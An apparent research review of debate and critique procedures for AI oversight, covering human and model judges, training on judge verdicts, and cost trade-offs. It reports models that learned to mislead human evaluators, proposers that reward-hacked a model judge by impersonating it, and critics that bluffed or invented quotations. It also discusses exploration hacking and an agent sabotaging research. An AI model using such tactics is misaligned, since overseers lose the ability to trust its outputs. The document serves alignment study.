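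These results may have more to do with following instructions than with changing beliefs. The judges had to answer from the assigned perspective and ignore their general knowledge, but could change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer might have been unconvinced, or might just have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective.

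Panels of models also behaved differently from panels of people. Voting after a debate brought no significant gain, and panels of seven were no better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64% when they combined different models and demographic profiles, but not when every member was Claude Sonnet 4. Forcing three copies of Claude to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority often adopted the majority's answer, whether or not it was right.

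Rahman and colleagues had better results with simulated people. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and pandemic views of their human judges, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters also knew those details. The human judges reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile reached 69.8%. But the profiles did not make GPT-4o's judgments more like those of the people it imitated. After debates, it agreed with its human counterpart 66% of the time with a profile and 68% without one.

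A procedure that helps a model judge may therefore fail with people, and vice versa. The finding that rebuttals rarely changed model judges' verdicts is thus limited evidence about human judges. A model may ignore a rebuttal because it already knows the answer or favours the first speaker, while a person new to the subject would have different reasons for ignoring it.

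## What changes when models are trained on the judge's verdicts?

Most of the experiments described so far used the judge's verdicts only to compare procedures. When developers use those verdicts as rewards, the models start adapting to the judge, and if the judge makes a mistake on a few answers, a model can learn to provoke it on most of them. Elasky and colleagues found that judges seldom changed a verdict after reading rebuttals, but did not study how rebuttals might affect training. Experiments from 2026 suggest that training a critic alongside the answering model can keep that model from learning to fool the judge, at least in mathematics. But the critics learned to bluff, and it is less clear when letting the answering model reply to them helps.

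### Rewards for right and wrong answers

Suppose a judge assesses the same session many times and accepts the answer in a fraction r of its verdicts. In consultancy, the consultant receives r as its reward. In critique, the proposer receives r and the critic can receive 1 − r, so each gains whatever the other loses. Debate can use the same rewards, with the proposer's rebuttals also earning r. The example below applies these rules to the two versions of the list function, with invented figures.

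| Procedure | Correct function: proposer / critic | Faulty function: proposer / critic | Proposer's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 0.9 / no critic | 0.7 / no critic | 0.2 |
| Critique, honest critic | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Critique, critic that invents flaws | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Debate, critic that invents flaws | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.5 |

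An honest critic exposes the faulty function, which makes writing the correct one much more rewarding for the proposer. But when the function is correct, the critic receives a reward of 0.1 for confirming it and 0.6 for falsely claiming that the lists are secretly shared. A critic trained on these rewards will tend to make the false claim, and the proposer then gains no more from being right than it would in consultancy.

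If the proposer can reply with a test that adds 7 to the first list, the critic's reward for the false claim is only 0.2, so the critic has little incentive to make it. The proposer can also use its reply to defend the faulty function, for instance with the misleading replacement test, so its reward for that function rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

The proposer may also learn to make errors that the critic does not mention. If the critic never tests for shared lists, the faulty function earns 0.7, as in consultancy, and training makes functions like it more common. A critic that is still being trained may learn to run the test, because doing so would raise its reward from 0.3 to 0.8, but a fixed critic will keep missing the flaw.

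If a critic lowered the proposer's reward by the same amount for right and wrong answers, the proposer would still gain as much from being right. It could therefore keep improving even while the judge rejected many of its correct answers.

All this assumes that the proposer chooses its own answer. If an experimenter assigns the answer, training can improve only the arguments, and it rewards skill in defending wrong answers as well as right ones. Arnesen and colleagues trained their models on assigned answers. The tactics their debaters learned also worked better than their consultants' on GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge.

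### Training on approval without a critic

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training models on approval affects the people who judge their answers. They trained small models to answer QuALITY questions and to write programs. For the questions, the reward came from a second model that predicted human ratings. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

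Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a story, with the text available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
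| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise. Those programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The function with `[[]] * n` passes a casual check, so training on evaluators' approval would reward it.

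When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore explains the result better than reinforcement learning itself does. But the models had only 7 billion parameters, and the reward for programs imitated how people test code rather than using their actual verdicts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can learn to mislead evaluators than it is of how often today's models do so.

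### Training the critic as well

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this problem when the judge is a model. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task well.

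The proposer was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, trained on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the proposer at the start, but the proposer soon overtook it. In the baseline, the judge read only the proposer's solution. In the version with a critic, the same model learned to be both proposer and critic, and the judge read the solution and one critique of it. The proposer's reward, r, was the average of eight verdicts, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

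The second version, which the paper calls debate, is a one-step critique with a critic that learns, because the proposer never answers the critic. The researchers also trained a model directly on the answer key to show roughly the best result they could expect.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
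| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The researchers rightly consider the third column more important than the two-point gain, because a developer who needs a model as judge usually has no answer key and so cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The judge's verdicts also matched the answer key for much longer when the judge had a critic. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. In the invented example from the first section, the trusting judge scores 0.35 and the suspicious one 0.41. In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily while the proposer's reward rose.

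The baseline proposer learned the crude trick of adding comments to its solutions in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the proposer did not learn this trick, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

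When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, they found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning correct mathematics did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

The evidence that the critic raises peak accuracy is weaker than the paper's 99.9% probability suggests. The calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which the researchers admit makes it overconfident. When they trained with a critic, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. Slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking, but it is less likely to explain why the impersonation never appeared.

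### Critics that bluff

Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Instructing the critic to present the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the request for honesty, as in the invented table.

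The critiques needed a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The main runs used limits of 50 to 150 words. The researchers think debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them, but they acknowledge that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

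In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because, after training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. They report that accuracy collapsed without the length limit, so the argument holds only while the proposer still does better by being right when the critic bluffs. The argument doesn't help someone who wants to read the critiques, such as a programmer reviewing code.

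One test supports the idea that the proposer can learn from a dishonest opponent. The researchers told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion and the proposer to give wrong answers, and they used a weaker judge. The proposer soon ignored its instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without these prompts. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge's verdicts got worse. But these models were only following a prompt, and a model that had learned deceptive goals in earlier training might not abandon them as easily.

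### What a reply adds during training

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal brought no advantage. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when the proposer could rebut the critique, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, accuracy came close to the level reached with the standard judge and a critique alone.

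The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it was rewarded because the weak judge often believed it. A reply gives the proposer a chance to expose such claims, as the theory of extra turns predicts. The transcripts are less encouraging, because the proposer also learned to use capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading the rebuttals, but the researchers cannot explain in detail why its verdicts improved.

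The critic caused more trouble in a concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues describe as having a similar set-up. The experiment used easier mathematics problems, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and critic and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. One version ended with the critique, while a longer one added a rebuttal and then a final message from the critic. In both versions, the trained proposers were more accurate than those trained on the judge's verdicts alone, but less accurate than those trained on the answer key. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the methods gave similar results.

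In the longer version, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first message and wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer respond. After the first 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising, which is possible if the judge rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones. Letting the proposer reply evidently gives little protection if the critic speaks again afterwards. But the comparison used only one random seed, which is too few to rank the two versions.

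Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the experiments to the easier problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and its trainers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). Carro and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that debate is promising for training, but that preventing models from exploiting the judge remains an open challenge.

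Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then gave every exchange a score, J, for how likely the solution was to be right. Choosing solutions with high scores imitates the pressure that training puts on a proposer. With a rebuttal, the ideal outcome is the solution a that achieves

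max over a, min over c, max over r, of J(a, c, r).

The proposer tries to maximize the score, the critic picks the critique c that lowers it most, and the proposer then picks the rebuttal r that raises it most. This is the numerical version of the alternating "there is" and "for every" described earlier.

On programming questions, when the judge had no critic, choosing the solutions it scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on logic puzzles, but they lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. The gains on programming and puzzles were larger than those from giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

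These rebuttals gave the proposer the last word, unlike in the Qwen experiment. The judge also gave its score without reasoning first, so it was weak in much the same way as the judge that benefited from rebuttals in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. On this evidence, rebuttals are most useful in training when the judge cannot check the critic's claims and the critic cannot add new ones afterwards.

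### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment found that choosing the most damaging critiques worked no better than using ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with the results of Kenton and colleagues. Their runs with a fixed critic did no better than training on the judge's verdicts alone, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer.

The amount of pressure on the proposer could explain the disagreement. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions gives the proposer few chances to find what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas a long training run gives it many. Arcadia Alignment also could not rule out a small benefit from stronger critics, because its estimates became noisier as it selected critiques more strictly. Its critics had no private reasoning, and they often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge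 reason to distrust them.

Another option is to reward the critic for the truth instead of for winning. CriticGPT's trainers could do this to some extent because the people rating its critiques knew where the planted bug was. Kenton and colleagues tried two such rewards, using an answer key and a fixed proposer. In one, the critic had to say whether a solution was correct, which it learned to do reasonably well. In the other, it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict, whether by supporting or opposing the solution, and progress was slow.

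The critic could therefore recognise wrong solutions but struggled to convince the judge that they were wrong. Kenton and colleagues suspect that critiques had too little effect on the judge's verdicts, or that the verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Saunders and colleagues found a related gap between detecting a flaw and stating it, and here there may be a further gap between stating a flaw and convincing the judge of it.

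A truth-based reward also requires answers that somebody already knows. Without them, developers could penalize a critic when the proposer's reply, a critique of the critique, shows that the critic's objection is false. The judge would still have to decide whether the objection was false, so the penalty would discourage only bluffs that a reply can expose.

### From accurate verdicts to a safe model

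Even a judge that always rewarded the right answer would not guarantee a safe model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what else a developer would have to show, using the example of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The argument has four main claims:

- Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
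- When both play those strategies, the model gives wrong answers at no more than a small, known rate.
- The error rate stays low after deployment.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim could fail if a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. A critic might withhold an objection to keep people from learning about it. The sketch calls this exploration hacking and says that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. One proposal is to keep training the critic while holding the proposer fixed. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking.

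Kenton and colleagues ran a simpler check, matching proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. After about 40% of the training steps, neither role was clearly improving. This suggests that training had settled, though not necessarily on the best strategies. The critic's reward had levelled off even though the truth-based experiments suggested that the critic could do better.

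The third claim depends on continued training. Developers would keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions during deployment and retrain the agent on the verdicts, since it might otherwise behave well only during training.

The fourth claim limits where the agent can work. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions before its next retraining and 0.1% of them are wrong. The developer must assume that the agent chose those ten errors to do the most damage together, and show that they still could not cause serious harm. The sketch therefore places the agent in an isolated data centre, which the developer resets after each task. The agent's only output is a research paper, which the developer uses only if it passes several separate debates.

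According to the sketch, current techniques probably cannot support a strong version of this argument. The sketch was written with prover-estimator debate in mind, the protocol meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou trained language models to play that game on long-text reasoning tasks and report in *When Debate Fails* that its theoretical assumptions systematically broke down. For example, the theory assumes that each player comes close to the best response to the other, which real training may not achieve.

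*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally. In industries with long experience of safety cases, engineers use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The paper argues that alignment researchers have borrowed the term but pay too little attention to this purpose. The criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because the sketch requires retraining for as long as the agent is in use. But the sketch covers one kind of harm from one agent, and would require another safety case for a separate model that advises the company's researchers.

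## When are extra steps worth the judge's time?

Whether a rebuttal is worth reading depends on what else the judge could do with the time. If many answers are still unchecked, reading one critique of each will usually catch more errors than using a longer procedure on some of them. Extra steps make more sense when the judge has time to check every answer, or when rejecting a good answer would do serious harm.

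### What the experiments report

Published experiments measure cost in different units, so the table can only set them side by side.

| Experiment | Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, pilot for the two-turn study | First arguments, then counter-arguments | Median of 73 seconds, then 56 more |
| Michael and colleagues | Debate or consultancy, judge decides when to stop | 2.7 rounds or 4.0 rounds, about 1,000 words a session |
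| Khan and colleagues | Three rounds of debate or consultancy | At most 900 words |
| Carro and colleagues | Three rounds of debate, then a group discussion in one condition | About 600 words at most, then 3 to 10 minutes |
| Elasky and colleagues | One critique or a full debate, model judge | 3 model messages or 7, including the answer and verdict |

The pilot by Parrish and colleagues has the most useful timings. They come from the 16 best judges, some of whom saw only quotations, without the arguments. The second round of material increased reading time by about three-quarters, and counter-arguments did not improve accuracy in the main experiment. Once the judges could open the story, they spent another 117 seconds on it, nearly as long as they had spent on both rounds combined. An extra message that told a judge exactly where to look might therefore save more time than it took to read.

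In the study by Michael and colleagues, debates were nearly 90% as long as consultancies, measured in characters. The paper describes them as 68% as long, but that figure matches the number of rounds, and debaters wrote more per round.

However, judges gained an average of 0.09 bits of information per round of debate, compared with 0.01 per round of consultancy. One bit would take a judge from 50% confidence to certainty. The scoring rule subtracted 0.05 on the same scale for each extra round, so the average gain exceeded the penalty in debate but not in consultancy. The averages include the first round, which carried no penalty, and later rounds of debate may have been less informative than the average.

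Judges can probably save time by not questioning the debaters. Khan and colleagues found that questions made no difference to accuracy in their debates, and Elasky and colleagues left them out after preliminary runs with model judges showed no significant effect. Developers can also use more computation to save the judge's time. CriticGPT's search, for example, picked one critique from many candidates.

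### How few items must a judge inspect?

In theory, a judge can decide even a very long debate quickly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate's query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict if the honest side plays as well as possible. The bits can come from the question's data or from the debate.

Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 1,025 switches are on. Flipping any switch changes the answer, so a judge working alone has to look at all of them. In a debate, Alice goes through the switches in order and writes down whether the running total is odd or even. This takes 1,024 steps after the first switch. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob points to one that is.

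The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 10 bits because 2^10 is 1,024, and then three more bits: Alice's entry before that step, the switch itself, and her entry after it. These 13 bits settle the question. If Alice has made no mistakes, any step Bob chooses will be correct.

The same method works for any question that a circuit of s simple logic gates can answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob points to one, and the judge needs at most

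log₂(s) + 3 bits.

If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must inspect at least log₂(n) bits, counting those from both the input and the debate. In the example, that means at least 11 bits. Letting the judge choose bits at random lowers this minimum by at most three.

The main theorem extends the result to every problem that a debate of manageable length can settle. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate, then Alice writes out each step the judge would take to check it, and Bob points to a faulty step. The number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

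Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 for an input of a million bits, regardless of the problem's complexity. That is close to the minimum, and their method achieves it only if the checking procedure has about as many steps as the input has bits. For a procedure with a trillion steps, their formula gives 43, which is still very low.

But inspecting a bit is very different from reading or understanding an argument. Alice's 1,024 entries do not count towards the total, and the definition doesn't limit how much the debaters may write. Each item the judge inspects is a 0 or a 1, and the judge knows in advance the rule it should satisfy. In a debate about a program, a single item might be the claim that a certain line can never run twice. To check that claim, a judge could need ten minutes and a good knowledge of the rest of the program.

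The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few inspections. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts the questions that its procedure puts to human judgment. This is somewhat closer to a person's workload, though some questions may take much longer than others.

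Experiments with people have not tested this saving, because their judges read whole transcripts. Khan and colleagues point out that the original debate proposal was stricter and had the judge assess only one component of the argument. The timings in the table are therefore for debates in which the judge reads more than the theory requires.

### An invented example with 100 answers

Suppose a judge has 100 answers to check, 40 of them wrong. With one critique, each answer takes 6 minutes, and the judge rejects 28 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. With a critique and a rebuttal, each answer takes 10 minutes, and the judge rejects 27 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. The last column assumes that the judge has only 600 minutes and checks a representative 60 of the 100 answers. All the figures are invented.

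| | One critique | With rebuttal, all answers | With rebuttal, 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's time | 600 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Answers checked | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Errors caught | 28 | 27 | About 16 |
| Errors missed in checked answers | 12 | 13 | About 8 |
| Right answers rejected | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 78% | 82% | 82% |

The rebuttal raises accuracy by four points, but in the same 600 minutes the judge catches 12 fewer errors.

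If every answer must have a verdict, the choice is between the first two columns. The rebuttal saves five right answers from rejection, lets one more error through, and takes 400 more minutes. Let R be the cost of rejecting a right answer and M the cost of missing an error, both in minutes of work. The rebuttal is worth having if

5R − M > 400.

If a missed error takes 100 minutes to repair later, the rebuttal is worth the judge's time only if rejecting a right answer wastes more than 100 minutes. If a missed error wastes more than five times as much time as a wrong rejection, the rebuttal does more harm than good even if it takes the judge no time.

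The rebuttal looks worse if the judge has only 600 minutes and the unchecked answers are used anyway. The 40 unchecked answers contain about 16 errors, which brings the total missed to about 24, compared with 12 under a single critique. But with the rebuttal, the judge wrongly rejects seven fewer answers. The single critique is better unless a wrong rejection is at least 1.7 times as bad as a missed error.

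If nobody uses the unchecked answers, about 81% of the accepted answers are right under either procedure, but the single critique yields 50 right answers and the rebuttal yields 33. More of the rejections are justified with the rebuttal, 84% compared with 74% for the single critique. That could matter to someone who reports each rejected program as a bug, because false reports waste other people's time.

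### Asking for a reply only when it might matter

A staged procedure would give every answer one critique and add a rebuttal only when the judge is unsure or the answer's author disputes the flaw. If the judge in the invented example read a rebuttal before confirming any rejection, the 38 answers initially rejected would require 152 minutes of rebuttals, at 4 minutes each. The total would be 752 minutes instead of 1,000.

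If rebuttals change only rejections, the judge would still catch 27 errors and wrongly reject five answers. In 600 minutes, the judge would get through about 80 answers with the staged procedure and catch 21 or 22 errors, which is still fewer than with a single critique.

Letting the model that wrote the answer choose when to dispute an objection would save more time if it disputed only the ten false ones. But a model that is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer has reason to dispute every rejection. Developers could penalize it for losing a dispute, but it would then also be penalized for honest replies that the judge wrongly rejected.

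The judge's own doubts are harder for a model to exploit, and they help to locate errors. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, human judges made about 12 errors in every 100 verdicts, about eight of them when they were less than 75% confident. Judges were that unsure in a third of cases, so adding rebuttals to those cases could reach about two-thirds of the errors.

Requesting more help only when the judge is unsure would save less time on unfamiliar science. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges who requested help whenever their confidence was below 85 would have done so for 72 of every 100 verdicts, and those 72 contained about 32 of the 39 errors. Judges in both studies reported their confidence after reading a full debate, so confidence after a single critique might be less informative.

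Neither kind of trigger is likely to find errors that the critic missed and the judge confidently accepted. The author has no reason to dispute an acceptance. A developer would need to check a random sample of accepted answers to find out how common such errors are.

### Tests of selective escalation

In the published tests, models decide when to consult other models. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) had one model answer a question and measured its uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. If the model was confident, the process stopped. Otherwise a second model challenged the answer and the first model revised it. If the first model was still uncertain, it received help from a supporting model and, if necessary, an expert one.

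The table shows accuracy and average length on 500 mathematics problems.

| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80.0%, 700 tokens | 73.0%, 1,000 tokens |
| Majority vote over seven attempts | 86.4%, 5,200 tokens | 73.8%, 7,300 tokens |
| Debate on every problem | 74.8%, 11,800 tokens | 73.8%, 16,100 tokens |
| Help only when uncertain | 87.2%, 1,100 tokens | 74.2%, 1,800 tokens |

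Selective help used much less compute than voting and was slightly more accurate. With Gemini, it also beat debate by a large margin, but this is less impressive because debate did worse than a single attempt. The debate was also a group discussion without an outside judge.

Even in the most confident group of answers, 14.5% were wrong. A threshold that let those answers through would have left their errors unchallenged.

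Disagreement among votes can show that a question is hard without showing that debate will help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports tests of whether disagreement among three votes identifies the questions where debate helps. On 300 questions that required linking several facts, debate between copies of Llama 3.1 8B beat the vote by 3.4 points overall. Its net effect was positive only where all three votes differed, but the questions it helped with were not concentrated at any one level of disagreement. Models often changed their answers during debate, and many of the changes were from right to wrong.

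The closest evidence from people comes from a two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues. In one version, judges were paid to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. After the counter-arguments, abstentions fell from 26.1% to 22.0% and correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, while wrong answers stayed at 13.3%. This is what a staged procedure is meant to achieve. But judges who saw only the quotations improved almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, so most of the gain may have come from taking a second look. In a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, passing only the AI's least confident verdicts to people raised accuracy, but those people received evidence rather than rebuttals.

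No published experiment seems to have tested the staged procedure with human judges. A good test would assign judges at random to five groups:

- one critique for every answer
- a critique and a rebuttal for every answer
- a rebuttal only when the judge is unsure or the author disputes the flaw
- rebuttals for the same share of answers, chosen at random
- a second look, without a rebuttal, when the judge is unsure or the author disputes the flaw

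The fourth group would show whether the trigger selects the right cases, and the fifth would show whether the rebuttal helps more than extra time alone. All the judges should work through a queue for the same number of hours, so that the researchers can measure both accuracy and errors caught per hour. The critics should make enough false objections to give the rebuttals something to correct. Before starting, the researchers could run the audit that Elasky and colleagues recommend, which checks whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

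Such an experiment would be feasible. It would need about 240 right answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong rejections from 10 in 60 to 5 in 60. If 40% of all answers were wrong, each group would need 400 answers, which would take 40 to 67 hours to judge at 6 to 10 minutes each. This estimate treats every verdict as independent, so the researchers would need more answers if each judge assessed many of them.
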